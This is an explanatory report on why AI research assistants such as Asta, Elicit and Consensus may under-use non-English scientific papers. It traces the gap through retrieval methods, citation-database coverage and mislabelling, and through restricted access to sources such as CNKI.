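# Language coverage gaps in AI research assistants and the science they miss

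## What is a language coverage gap in an AI research assistant?

An AI research assistant has a language coverage gap if it uses relevant work in languages other than English less often than equally relevant work in English. These assistants, which include Elicit, Consensus, OpenAI's Deep Research and Asta from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), use a language model (a program that has learned from large quantities of text to read and write prose) to find, read and summarise scientific literature. A researcher types a question and gets back a short review with citations, usually within minutes. The review cites only a tiny fraction of the papers on the subject, and language may affect which ones are included.

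The selection probably matters beyond the single report. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, argue that papers in such reports are more likely to be cited by the reports' readers. They describe Ai2's public record of Asta's citations as containing about 4 million citations from 113,000 questions.

### From question to cited answer

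Asta is one of the easier assistants to examine because Ai2 published the code and design of Scholar QA, the program that produces its reports. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of the program. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked the live system ten questions and recorded its counts. In one, they asked how well the h-index, a citation-based score for researchers, measures impact, and what its limitations and variants are.

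A language model first rewrites the question as two search queries. A string of keywords goes to an index of more than 100 million abstracts, and a fuller paraphrase goes to an index of 285.6 million short passages from 11.7 million open-access papers. The searches can return at most 20 abstracts and 256 passages; for the h-index question they returned 5 and 248. Another model, the reranker, compares each text closely with the question and keeps the best 50. A language model then goes through these paper by paper, copies out the sentences relevant to the question and discards irrelevant papers. It drafts an outline, sorts the quotes under headings and writes the report one section at a time. For the h-index question, Asta took about three minutes to produce some 1,900 words with 94 in-text citations to 40 papers.

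The answer cited 40 papers, although Asta had listed only 30 as relevant. This may be partly because, when a quoted sentence cites another paper, Scholar QA's model can also use that paper's abstract and cite it. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa suspect there are further selection steps that users cannot see. For a question about webometrics, the quantitative study of the web, Asta listed 25 papers as relevant but cited only 8. When the researchers asked the same questions again four days later, the list of cited papers changed.

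Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation. The model writes from documents it has just looked up instead of relying on memory alone. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the reason for this, reporting that GPT-4 models asked for recent literature without a search fabricated citations in 78 to 90 per cent of cases. In the OpenScholar system, which laid the groundwork for Scholar QA according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), the model also criticises its first draft and can search again for whatever is missing.

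Deep research agents plan and run many searches by themselves before they write. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes their designs as converging on one cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. Running more searches gives an agent more chances to reach a paper in Japanese, but only if it writes a query that can find one.

### How a search finds a paper

Lexical search matches the words of the query with the words of the document. BM25, the standard formula, adds up a score for each query word that a document contains. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and longer documents score lower for the same matches. A Spanish article on the h-index uses terms such as "índice h" and "evaluación de investigadores", so an English query about the h-index and researcher evaluation shares almost nothing with it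 except the letter h. Languages with the same alphabet have some overlap in names and loan words. Galuščáková, Oard and Nair (2021), in *Cross-language Information Retrieval*, recall a half-serious remark that a search engine can treat French as misspelled English. The same remark would not apply to Chinese, which uses a different script.

Ranked search, as they explain it, relies on searchers to choose words likely to appear in the documents they want and to recognise those documents in the results. Someone who cannot read the documents' language will struggle to do either. An AI research assistant largely removes the problem of recognition, since current models can read dozens of languages. Choosing the right words remains a problem as long as the search is lexical and the query is in English.

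A dense retriever instead turns the query and every document into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and ranks the documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's. Training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar embeddings, so two texts can match without sharing a word, even across languages if the training text covered both. Valentini, Kozlowski and Larivière (2025), in *CLIRudit*, found that large dense retrievers could match English keywords to French abstracts about as well as a search over human translations did. *Language Bias in Information Retrieval* (2025) reports a larger language bias for BM25 than for a dense retriever.

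Many assistants combine embedding similarity with keyword matching. Scholar QA's passage search, for example, weights embedding similarity at 0.6 and BM25, a keyword-matching score, at 0.4. A Spanish passage that shares no words with an English query therefore scores zero on BM25, however closely its meaning matches.

A ranking rule can also work against non-English papers without referring to language. OpenScholar, built by Asai and colleagues, fetches the ten most-cited papers for each keyword and adds citation counts to its reranker's scores. Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière (2025) found in *A smack of all neighbouring languages* that 98.89 per cent of the references in a very large corpus pointed to English documents, although English made up only 94 per cent of articles in 1990 and 86 per cent in 2023. Some of that difference arises because databases record citations to non-English work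 less completely, but the missing citations can still lower a paper's ranking because the software uses only recorded counts.

The usual measure of a search is recall, the share of all relevant documents that it returns. If 40 relevant papers exist and the first 100 results contain 30 of them, recall at 100 is 0.75. Recall matters a great deal in an AI research assistant because the later steps only narrow the selection. If the search misses a paper, the assistant can't use it in its answer unless the model follows a reference to it or searches again.

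### Language of publication, country and language of study

The language coverage gap concerns only the language in which a paper is published. People often confuse this with the country of its authors or the language it studies.

An author's country is a poor guide to the language of a paper. Pradier and colleagues found that researchers in Italy publish almost entirely in English, while researchers in Brazil do so far less. Portugal is at the opposite end of the range from Brazil, even though the two countries share a language. An assistant could therefore cite many papers from laboratories in Milan and Lisbon without citing any in Italian or Portuguese. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) tested the papers that several language models recommend and found that the authors' gender, race and type of country did not differ significantly from real-world proportions. That is some reassurance about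 where authors live, but it leaves open whether the same models would recommend a paper in Korean.

The language a paper studies is separate from the language it is written in. In *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026) analysed 15,645 peer reviews from conferences in natural language processing, the field that builds software for human language. They found much higher rates of bias in reviews of papers on languages other than English. One reviewer wanted a paper about Korean to test its method on Japanese as well. Papers at these conferences are written in English, so a study of Korean grammar presented there counts as English-language work.

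A non-English paper may still be partly in English. Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* that most non-English papers also have a title, abstract and keywords in English. OpenAlex, a large open citation database, infers a paper's language from its abstract or title, not its full text. As a result, they estimate, it labels about 5.5 million Chinese articles as English.

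In *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science*, Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland (2016) searched Google Scholar for documents on biodiversity conservation and checked samples by hand. They found neither a title nor an abstract in English for 48 per cent of the 95 documents retrieved with Spanish search terms and 35 per cent of the 80 retrieved with Japanese terms. Google Scholar also includes reports and other informal literature, which probably explains part of the contrast with journal databases, but more than half of the Spanish documents without an English title or abstract were journal articles, books or theses. Papers with English titles can also be missed. Amano had published six papers in Japanese with English titles, and a Google Scholar search for those titles failed to find four of them.

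An English abstract makes a Spanish article only partly accessible to an assistant like Asta. The article can come up in the abstract search, which has 20 places, but its methods and results are in Spanish and have to compete for the 256 places in the passage search. The assistant may then cite the article based on its abstract alone.

### The gap as a product of three probabilities

An assistant can use a paper only if the index contains it, the search returns it and the model then cites it. The chance of all three is a product:

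P(used) = P(indexed) × P(retrieved | indexed) × P(cited | retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that". "Retrieved" here covers every route by which a paper's text reaches the model, a followed reference included. The language coverage gap is then a ratio:

gap = P(used) for non-English papers ÷ P(used) for English papers of equal relevance

A ratio of 1 means a non-English paper has the same chance as an equally relevant English one, and a ratio of 0.5 means it has half the chance.

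Suppose that, across many questions, 1,000 relevant papers exist in English and 1,000 equally relevant ones exist in other languages. The figures here and below are invented.

| Step | English papers left | Non-English papers left | Non-English rate ÷ English rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Indexed | 900 (90%) | 700 (70%) | 0.78 |
| Retrieved | 450 (50% of those indexed) | 280 (40%) | 0.80 |
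| Cited | 180 (40% of those retrieved) | 84 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Whole chain | 18% | 8.4% | 0.47 |

No single step reduces a non-English paper's chances relative to an English paper's by more than a quarter, but together the steps reduce the ratio to 0.47. Fixing one step therefore helps only modestly. Full parity in retrieval, for example, would raise the ratio to 0.58. If the index held no non-English papers, even the best multilingual retriever would make no difference.

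The rates in the formula can be multiplied only if each is measured on the papers that passed the previous step. Published rates for indexing, recall and citation don't meet this condition because they come from different studies of different papers. For instance, Valentini and colleagues built their test collection from articles with abstracts and keywords in both French and English, on a Canadian platform for the arts, humanities and social sciences, while counts of what a database holds include papers with no English in them.

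Another invented example illustrates the error. Suppose half of the non-English papers have English abstracts, and that 90 per cent of these are indexed and 60 per cent of the indexed ones are retrieved. For the other half, the rates are 30 and 20 per cent. Overall, 30 per cent of the papers are both indexed and retrieved. An analyst who multiplied the average indexing rate, 60 per cent, by a retrieval rate measured only on papers with English abstracts, also 60 per cent, would get 36 per cent, which is too high. Using the retrieval rate from an even mix of both kinds, 40 per cent, would give 24 per cent, which is too low.

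Scholar QA keeps 50 texts for every question, so a paper's chance of being kept depends on the other texts it is ranked against. The collection that Valentini and colleagues searched holds 16,389 French documents and no English ones. Recall on this collection shows whether an English query can find a French abstract, but not whether that abstract would still be kept if it were ranked alongside many English papers.

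### Underweighting or scarcity

An assistant may cite few non-English papers simply because few relevant ones exist. If 90 per cent of the relevant papers on a topic are in English, an assistant that draws 25 citations independently and without regard to language would still cite only English papers in about 7 per cent of its reports (0.9 to the power of 25). With 95 per cent of the papers in English, the figure rises to 28 per cent. One all-English reference list is therefore weak evidence of a coverage gap, but a hundred of them, on topics with a substantial literature in other languages, would be hard to explain without one.

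Citation researchers correct for supply by dividing a language's share of references by its share of publications. In an example from Pradier and colleagues, papers in one language give half their references to work in that language, which accounts for a tenth of all publications, so the ratio is 5. Pradier and colleagues find that papers in English cite English almost exclusively because there is so much English work to cite, not because of a disproportionate preference. An assistant's output needs the same correction, and then a further one by topic, because a language's share of all science may differ from its share of the work on, for example, wetlands in Argentina.

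Yang, Jänich and colleagues (2024), in *Language Fairness in Multilingual Information Retrieval*, build relevance into their definition of fairness, under which equally relevant documents should, on average, get the same rank whatever their language. They check this separately at each level of relevance with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which assesses whether several groups could plausibly share the same average rank. Separating the levels mattered on their data. An older measure, which compares each language's exposure with a target share, tracked recall so closely (a correlation of 0.93 over the first 1,000 results) that it was in effect measuring how much of the relevant material the search found.

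By that standard, an assistant systematically underweights non-English papers if it is less likely to use them than equally relevant English papers, across many questions and repeated runs of each. Repeated runs are needed because Asta's citations are unstable. People who can read the papers have to judge their relevance, unless an experiment gives the assistant the same paper in two languages and tests whether the language changes the paper's chance of being used.

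People could reasonably disagree about the role of quality. An assistant that favours large clinical trials will cite less from a literature of small ones, and few would call that a language bias. A preference for highly cited papers is harder to defend, since citations may depend on language. The purpose of the search also matters. Yang and colleagues point out that a user with one specific question needs only a good source or two, in any language, whereas someone who wants a broad understanding of a problem may care how coverage differs between languages. Most literature reviews aim for that broad understanding.

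Human authors also favour English, so their citations are not a neutral benchmark. Even in the countries that publish least in English, at least 92 per cent of references are to English publications. An assistant could fall well short of treating languages equally and still do no worse than the researchers who use it.

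## How much science is not in English, and do citation databases hold it?

An assistant cannot find a paper that is missing from its index, so a coverage gap may start there. How much is lost this way depends on how much science exists in languages other than English. No complete list of the world's papers exists, so researchers count within particular databases, and their estimates of the non-English share range from about 4 per cent to about a third.

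### The share of English in three databases

Web of Science, owned by Clarivate, and Scopus, owned by the publisher Elsevier, are subscription databases with strict rules about which journals they include. OpenAlex is free and includes nearly all the scholarly material it can collect. Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado (2026), in *The 'Big Three' of Scientific Information*, counted the journal articles, reviews and letters from 2015 to 2024 in each database.

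| Database | All documents | Share in English | Documents in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 23.9 million | 96.2% | 0.9 million |
| Scopus | 27.3 million | 90.8% | 2.5 million |
| OpenAlex | 54.1 million | 77.5% | 12.2 million |

OpenAlex has nearly twice as many English documents as the Web of Science Core Collection and about 13 times as many in other languages. Researchers usually mean the Core Collection when they say "Web of Science", but in September 2025 Clarivate added a separate collection of more than 32 million documents to the platform. Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado describe this addition as an assimilation of OpenAlex.

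Most of the difference between Scopus and Web of Science in the share of documents in English comes from Chinese-language documents. Scopus has 1.2 million of them, and Web of Science has fewer than 90,000. Without these documents, Scopus would be 95.0 per cent English and Web of Science 96.5 per cent.

Spanish accounts for 2.8 per cent of OpenAlex, Indonesian 2.4, Portuguese 2.3, Russian 2.2 and Japanese 2.0. These figures rely on OpenAlex's own language labels, which are often wrong.

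### Why OpenAlex mistakes Chinese papers for English ones

Céspedes and colleagues measured how often OpenAlex's language labels are wrong, using a sample of 6,836 articles published between 2000 and 2020. The sample had up to 50 articles for each of the database's 55 languages, another 285 for each of the 11 most common languages, spread evenly over subjects, and an extra 1,000 labelled English. Fourteen people looked for the full text of every article and recorded its language. They could not find 986 articles and could not determine the language of another 103, which left 5,747. Because rare languages were heavily overrepresented in the sample, the team weighted each article by the number of OpenAlex articles it represented.

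About 14.7 per cent of the articles had the wrong language label. OpenAlex was 75 per cent English for these years according to its own labels, and about 68 per cent after correction. No other language reached 5 per cent of OpenAlex, even after correction. Web of Science was 96.4 per cent English over the same period.

The errors probably arise because OpenAlex infers an article's language from its abstract or title alone, using a free program called langdetect. If OpenAlex collected the English abstract of a Chinese article, langdetect correctly detects English, and OpenAlex labels the whole article as English. Langdetect also supports only 55 languages. Serbian is not one of them, so every Serbian article in the sample was labelled as another language.

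For several large languages, most of the errors are articles mislabeled as English. Besides the 5.5 million Chinese articles, Céspedes and colleagues estimate that OpenAlex labels about 4 million articles in Russian and 3.6 million in Korean as English. It holds almost three times as many Russian articles as its labels indicate, and about twice as many Chinese ones. More English papers, however, are mislabeled as French or German than the reverse.

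The estimates in millions are rougher than they look. The team sampled 1,335 articles labelled English, and a little over 3 per cent of those it could check were in Chinese, so the 5.5 million figure is based on roughly 40 papers.

Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, traced the Chinese errors to a single supplier. The number of papers from China that OpenAlex labels as English rose to the level of the United States by 2011 and then fell steeply until 2016, while Web of Science and Scopus showed steady growth. To test whether OpenAlex had wrongly placed foreign institutions in China, the team checked the 50 largest institutions that had papers in 2011 and none in 2016, and found that all 50 were Chinese.

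OpenAlex had papers from 4,506 journals in 2011 that it no longer covered in 2016, and 92 per cent of those papers came from China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), China's largest bibliographic database. CNKI supplied 60 to 70 per cent of the supposedly English papers from China between 2003 and 2011, but its share fell to 34.7 per cent by 2014 and close to zero by 2016. Zheng and colleagues read a sample of these papers and found that 99 per cent were in Chinese. They suspect that CNKI tightened access for users abroad, which blocked automated collection, but they could not inspect either organisation's systems and call the evidence circumstantial.

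The collapse in OpenAlex's coverage of Chinese articles matters more for an AI research assistant than the wrong labels do, because a search can still find a mislabelled article through its English abstract but can't find one that OpenAlex never collected. For 2015 to 2024, OpenAlex has about 616,000 documents labelled Chinese, half as many as Scopus, even though it is twice as large overall. The correction from 75 to 68 per cent also should not be applied to the newer figure of 77.5 per cent, because much of the correction came from CNKI papers, and OpenAlex has very few of those from recent years.

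The two studies disagree about Korean. Zheng and colleagues sampled 200 English-labelled papers from South Korea for each of five years and found that few were in another language, which is hard to reconcile with 3.6 million mislabelled articles. Missing institution data might explain the difference. Up to 61.5 per cent of OpenAlex records name no institution, according to work that Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado review, and Zheng's team could only sample papers that listed a South Korean one. Their sample could therefore miss a small Korean-language journal with poor records that the other study counted.

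Language labels are much more reliable for papers that Web of Science also covers. Mongeon and colleagues (2025), whose work appears in the same review, compared more than 6.6 million records from 2021 to 2023 that were in both databases and found that the language labels differed in only 0.6 per cent. The errors therefore seem to lie mainly in older records and in journals that Web of Science leaves out.

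### How selection rules keep journals out

Clarivate's editors judge a journal for Web of Science on 28 criteria, 24 for editorial quality and four for impact, which they measure mainly by citations. A journal that falls short on impact can still enter the Emerging Sources Citation Index, a less demanding part of Web of Science with about 9,500 journals. Scopus receives around 3,500 applications a year. About a third meet its minimum standards, and it accepts half of those, or roughly 600 journals. Its conditions include an abstract in English and references in the Roman alphabet. Web of Science also requires English abstracts, as Ruiter points out in *Towards Citation Justice*.

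A citation threshold probably works against journals in languages other than English. A nursing journal in Portuguese is likely to get many of its citations from other Portuguese-language journals. If Web of Science doesn't index those journals, its editors see few of the citations, and the journal looks unimportant. If they leave it out, its own citations of the other journals aren't counted either.

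Most journals can meet the requirement for an English abstract, because most non-English articles already have one. That requirement excludes more of the literature written for local readers, such as the many Spanish conservation documents that Amano and colleagues found without an English abstract. The requirement for references in the Roman alphabet adds no work for a Spanish journal, but a Russian or Japanese journal has to convert its reference lists.

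Khanna and colleagues (2022) studied more than 25,000 journals that use Open Journal Systems, a free publishing program, and found that four-fifths of them were in the Global South. According to Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado, Web of Science covers 1.2 per cent of these journals, Scopus 5.7 per cent and OpenAlex 63.8 per cent. The Global South figure counts journals by country, and many of them may publish in English, but journals using the program appear in some 60 languages.

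Tennant (2020), in *Web of Science and Scopus are not global databases of knowledge*, argues that both databases are structurally biased against research in languages other than English, and that funders should build a non-profit alternative under community control. Selection does give readers some protection from bad journals. Donner (2025) took 400 journals from a list of predatory titles, which charge authors and skip proper review, and found 36.5 per cent of them in OpenAlex. But OMICS, the most notorious publisher in that study, publishes in English and has more than 215,000 records there. Predatory publishing inflates the English count too, so it can't explain why OpenAlex has so much more in other languages.

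Relying on DOIs (digital object identifiers), which are permanent codes for documents, can also exclude research, though less visibly. Crossref, an agency that registers DOIs, supplies OpenAlex with about 150 million works. OpenAlex also accepts documents without a DOI, and has 21.7 million of them from 2015 to 2022 alone. But a journal that cannot afford DOIs has to reach OpenAlex by another route, such as a university repository. Céspedes and colleagues leave open how much research OpenAlex misses for this reason.

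Missing DOIs also distort comparisons between databases. Researchers use DOIs to match records, so they miss a paper without one even if both databases have it. This method finds 92 per cent of Web of Science documents from 2015 to 2024 in OpenAlex, but the true overlap may be higher.

Databases with a large overlap can still return different search results. Ruiter looked for work on dementia among Indigenous peoples and got 592 results in Web of Science and 1,217 in OpenAlex. Of 1,439 different titles, only 165 came up in both, and 405 came up in Web of Science alone. Given the 92 per cent overlap, most of those 405 were probably in OpenAlex too, but the search missed them. The two searches worked slightly differently, and OpenAlex more often lacks abstracts, so the query had less text to match.

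### Differences between fields

The share of English also depends on the subject. Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado sorted the documents from all three databases into the same five fields.

| Field | Web of Science | Scopus | OpenAlex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 91.2% | 88.6% | 70.7% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 95.8% | 92.5% | 92.4% |
| Life and earth sciences | 97.9% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
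| Physical sciences and engineering | 98.6% | 92.9% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 98.7% | 92.5% | 94.0% |

Social scientists and humanities scholars publish more in other languages than researchers in other fields do, as one would expect of people who study national law, schools or literature. The OpenAlex column, however, covers only the 67 per cent of documents that the sorting program could place in a field. Subtracting these from the totals shows that only 54 per cent of the rest are in English. The column therefore omits about 8.2 million of OpenAlex's 12.2 million non-English documents, and the true English share is probably lower than shown in some or all of these fields.

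Looking only at broad fields also misses subjects with a strong local literature. Amano and colleagues searched Google Scholar for the words "biodiversity" and "conservation" in 16 languages and found 75,513 documents from 2014, of which 64.4 per cent were in English. Spanish accounted for 12.6 per cent, Portuguese 10.3, simplified Chinese 6.0 and French 3.0, and the other 11 languages together made up less than 4 per cent.

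This is far below the English share in Web of Science, which is 98 per cent for life and earth sciences. Some of the difference comes from the informal literature in Google Scholar, but such documents can matter a great deal in conservation. The Argentine branch of Wetlands International, a conservation organisation, had produced more than 20 technical publications on wetlands over two decades, and only two were available in English. The percentages are rough because they come from the raw results of a two-word search for a single year, now more than a decade old.

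### What the national databases hold

Much of the work that Web of Science and Scopus leave out is in databases that serve one country or language. The largest by far is CNKI. In training slides from January 2021, CNKI (2021) listed more than 56.1 million articles from over 8,800 Chinese journals, going back to 1915, and about 415,000 doctoral theses. East View, which distributes and sells the database, lists more than 70 million articles from over 10,000 journals in an undated but apparently later fact sheet, *China Academic Journals*. It claims that these make up 99.9 per cent of the academic journals published in mainland China. Even the lower article total is more than half the size of the Web of Science Core Collection, which has 97 million records in all languages.

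The global databases hold only a fraction of this. If just a tenth of CNKI's 56 million articles dated from 2015 to 2024, that would still be more than four times as many Chinese documents as Scopus has for those years. OpenAlex's coverage was far from complete even while it was collecting from CNKI. Zheng and colleagues found that it had picked up a low and erratic proportion of the CNKI articles from Tsinghua University and Peking University, which are among China's most prominent.

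Such omissions affect estimates of how much science each country produces. Xie and Freeman (2019), in *Bigger than You Thought*, estimate that China's contribution is far larger than the share of Scopus papers with Chinese addresses, partly because that share excludes Chinese-language journals outside Scopus.

Russia's eLIBRARY.RU holds abstracts or full texts for more than 29 million articles from over 5,600 journals, according to the University of Tartu Library's *Database for Russian scientific publications*. Japan's main platform for scholarly society journals is J-STAGE, run by the Japan Science and Technology Agency. It held 4,100 titles and 5.75 million articles on 1 November 2024, including conference proceedings and discontinued titles, according to slides from the agency (Kubota, 2024).

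| National database | Articles, all years | Main language | Documents in that language, 2015–2024: Web of Science | Scopus | OpenAlex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNKI | 56–70 million | Chinese | 88,000 | 1,210,000 | 616,000 |
| eLIBRARY.RU | 29 million | Russian | 117,000 | 255,000 | 1,178,000 |
| J-STAGE | 5.8 million | Japanese | under 19,000 | 76,000 | 1,077,000 |

Subtracting one column from another would be a mistake because the national totals go back decades and include work in English. At J-STAGE (2024), 42 per cent of titles are in Japanese, 37 per cent mix Japanese and English, and 15 per cent are in English. The totals also include items that are not research. Céspedes and colleagues checked their OpenAlex sample by hand and found that 19 per cent of the items listed as articles were not articles, and national databases may well have the same problem.

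The table shows that a large national literature can enter a global database. OpenAlex has more than a million recent documents in Japanese, at least 55 times as many as Web of Science. It also labels Spanish and Portuguese documents correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. Céspedes and colleagues suggest that this is because Latin America's strong open platforms, such as SciELO and Redalyc, give OpenAlex good records to collect. Most of CNKI's articles are missing from OpenAlex because it no longer collects them, even though many have English abstracts that an English search could match.

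If OpenAlex lacks 10 million Chinese articles from 2015 to 2024, adding them would lower its English share from 77.5 to 65 per cent. Adding 20 million would lower it to 57 per cent. The 10 and 20 million figures are invented, but 10 million over ten years is plausible for a database that held 56 million articles by 2021. Allowing also for the papers that OpenAlex wrongly labels as English, a reasonable guess is that between a quarter and two-fifths of recent journal articles are in languages other than English. This guess does not measure how good or useful those articles are.

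### Is 98 per cent of science in English?

The common claim that about 98 per cent of scientific publications are in English is true of Web of Science if only the physical, life, earth, mathematical and computer sciences are counted. In those fields, 98.4 per cent of its documents from 2015 to 2024 are in English. Adding medicine lowers the figure to 97.2 per cent, and adding the social sciences and humanities as well lowers it to 96.7 per cent. The figure for the whole database is 96.2 per cent, which includes documents that could not be assigned to a field. In Scopus, the same count without medicine and the social sciences gives 91.8 per cent.

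The claim holds for the natural sciences in a database that requires English abstracts and gives weight to citations. As a statement about all science it is circular, because the database's entry rules favour English. Pradier and colleagues report a similar figure, nearly 99 per cent, but it is the share of references that point to English documents, so it measures what researchers cite rather than what they publish.

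How often we should expect an assistant to cite only English papers depends on the share of relevant papers that are in English. If that share were 98 per cent, an assistant that picked 25 relevant papers at random would cite only English ones in 60 per cent of its reports. If it were 68 per cent, as in the corrected OpenAlex, this would happen in fewer than one report in 10,000. Most topics probably lie between these two figures, so a test for a coverage gap should take each topic's English share from a database whose journals were not selected by language.

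## Which papers can AI research assistants search?

Most AI research assistants search copies of a few large open indexes, mainly OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar (a free academic search engine from Ai2), instead of collecting papers themselves. They therefore lack most of what those indexes lack. *AI Tools for Literature Search* (Lahrsow and Baumgarten, 2024), an overview for Tübingen University Library last revised in May 2026, describes 15 tools for finding papers, nine of which use Semantic Scholar for some or all of their data. Someone who checks one assistant's answer with a second may be searching many of the same records again.

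### What the makers disclose

Elicit gives the fullest account of its sources. As of December 2026, it searches more than 138 million papers from Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and PubMed, a US index of medical research. It leaves out books and dissertations and acknowledges "some gaps in Chinese publications". According to Elicit's *Languages other than English*, the company designed the tool for English, and its sources are mostly in English. Questions in other languages may work, but the company does not vouch for the answers, and such questions use up a subscriber's allowance faster. Elicit said in an earlier version of this policy that it was not trying to improve results in other languages.

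Elicit cites a 2025 study by Rajit and colleagues as evidence of broad coverage, in which OpenAlex held 98.6 per cent of 1,249 papers from international clinical guidelines. The study is weak evidence about language coverage because its sample contained only papers that the guideline authors had already found, presumably in the usual databases. If they missed a Chinese trial, its absence from OpenAlex would not lower the percentage.

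Elicit's 138 million papers are also far fewer than the 243 million it counts in OpenAlex alone, because it removes duplicates and incomplete records. Another assistant, Keenious, keeps about 188 million of the more than 300 million works in OpenAlex after removing junk, duplicates and predatory journals, according to its *Understanding Our Data Source*. Neither company's account breaks down the discarded records by language. If records of non-English papers are more often incomplete, this cleaning removes a larger share of them, and the English share of what remains will be higher than in OpenAlex.

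Keenious detects each paper's language itself instead of using OpenAlex's labels, then matches results to the language of the query, so an English question brings up English papers by default. Users can get results in another language, but only if they think to select it. Keenious' *Cross language search* gives the example of a French query with German results, which relies on Microsoft's translation service.

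Consensus searches about 200 million papers from OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, according to a 2025 guide from Singapore Management University. Bentley University's *What is Consensus AI* says the company also crawls the scholarly web to fill gaps. Neither guide breaks the papers down by language. Lahrsow and Baumgarten list country among Consensus's filters, but country is a poor substitute for language.

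Semantic Scholar has more than 230 million papers. Lahrsow and Baumgarten consider it suited to papers in English, with no focus on other languages, and praise how honestly its limitations are disclosed compared with those of other tools. Asta takes its abstracts from Semantic Scholar but has only about 108 million, covering less than half of Semantic Scholar's papers.

Scopus AI is Elsevier's assistant for its Scopus database, so Scopus's selection rules also limit what it can search. According to a review in Library Learning Space (2025), comparable tools search only titles and abstracts. Scopus AI may work the same way.

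In November 2025, Google launched Google Scholar Labs, which answers questions by drawing on the whole of Google Scholar. Google does not publish how large Google Scholar is. Lahrsow and Baumgarten describe it as roughly twice as large as Semantic Scholar, but they rely on a 2018 study. Ray explains in *How do I find newspaper and journal articles* that users can set ordinary Google Scholar to search in particular languages.

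Deep research agents that use the open web have no fixed collection of papers. They can open any page that their search engine lists and the website allows them to read, including free articles on J-STAGE or SciELO. Some general assistants can also search a scholarly index directly. For example, Anthropic offers a connector that lets its assistant, Claude, search Consensus. The connector has filters for year, study design, human studies and field, but not for language. Through this connector, Claude can find only papers that Consensus includes.

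| Tool | Sources | Size | Treatment of other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, PubMed | 138 million papers (December 2026) | Designed for English; quality elsewhere "varies widely" |
| Consensus | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, own crawl | About 200 million papers (2025) | No policy in the library guides |
| Semantic Scholar | Own index | Over 230 million papers (May 2026) | No focus on them, according to Lahrsow and Baumgarten |
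| Asta | Semantic Scholar, open-access full texts | 108 million abstracts, 12 million full texts (May 2026) | No policy in the library guides |
| Keenious | Part of OpenAlex | 188 million works (undated) | Results match the query's language unless the user changes it |
| Scopus AI | Scopus | 27.3 million documents from 2015–2024 | Scopus requires an English abstract |
| Google Scholar Labs | Google Scholar | Not published | Librarians recommend it for non-English work |
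| Web-based deep research agents | Open web | No fixed collection | Depends on the search engine and the websites |

Makers also advertise the languages an assistant can converse in, but these aren't necessarily the languages of the papers it searches. Oxford University Press lists 12 languages besides English for the study assistant in its Oxford Insight service, but the titles the assistant cites are in English.

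### Why an indexed paper may still be unreadable

An index may hold only a paper's title and abstract. According to *Searching with AI*, a June 2026 library guide from Stockholm University, most AI search services search only this kind of information and typically write summaries from abstracts. Some records lack an abstract, and Keenious acknowledges that its search has more trouble finding those.

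A paywall has much the same effect. Elicit reads a complete paper if it is open access, or if the user has a subscription and installs Elicit's browser extension. Otherwise it uses the title and abstract. Paywalls probably affect some languages more than others, since many Latin American journals are free to read on platforms such as SciELO, while CNKI sells most of its full texts by subscription.

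Even a free PDF may contain only scanned images of the printed pages. Software has to recognise the characters in those images before an assistant can search or quote the text. This problem mostly affects older work, and national databases hold a lot of it.

Websites can also turn away crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines, through a file called robots.txt, which well-behaved crawlers obey. In August 2024 the Chinese search company Baidu used this file to exclude Google's and Bing's crawlers from Baidu Baike, its encyclopedia of almost 30 million entries, according to The Digital Insider's *Baidu restricts Google and Bing from scraping content for AI training*. A journal platform can use the same method, and an agent that relies on Google or Bing would then get no results from that platform.

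### CNKI and readers outside China

CNKI is the most important case of blocked access because it holds so much of one country's research. Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* reports that CNKI holds an estimated 95 per cent of all academic literature written in Chinese. According to Sixth Tone, an online magazine based in Shanghai, CNKI accounts for more than 90 per cent of searches and downloads of academic publications in China.

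The limits on overseas readers had two separate causes. China's market regulator began an antitrust investigation of CNKI in May 2022, and the resulting copyright problems led CNKI to withdraw some journal articles. Han reported in the *South China Morning Post* that CNKI's operator notified foreign institutions on 17 March 2023 that it would suspend several databases from 1 April. The suspension affected dissertations, conference proceedings, patents and statistics, but not journals. California Digital Library's *Select CNKI resources undergo temporary suspension* attributes it to an audit of CNKI's compliance with Chinese laws on cross-border data. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) describes it as apparently a response to a directive from the security services.

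In *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (Council on East Asian Libraries, 2023), four librarians' associations protested the suspension and asked CNKI to restore full access. They also asked it to stop deleting records of withdrawn material from its indexes, so that readers could at least find out that the material existed. For an AI assistant, the deletions would be worse than the loss of full text, because many assistants work from abstracts but none can find a deleted record.

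Access returned in stages. Lingnan University Library (2023) in Hong Kong regained access to the dissertations by July 2023. In the United States, East View's *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2024) shows that conference proceedings, census data, statistical yearbooks, and dissertations in the humanities, education, social sciences and economics were available again by March 2024. The other seven dissertation series, which by elimination must include the natural sciences, engineering and medicine, were still suspended.

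A month later, the University of California had access to all the dissertations again, according to California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024). Some journal articles were still missing while CNKI reviewed their copyright, and users could not download them or find them in a search. A later version of East View's chart still lists patents and the Chinese Hospitals Knowledgebase, a medical collection, among the suspended items.

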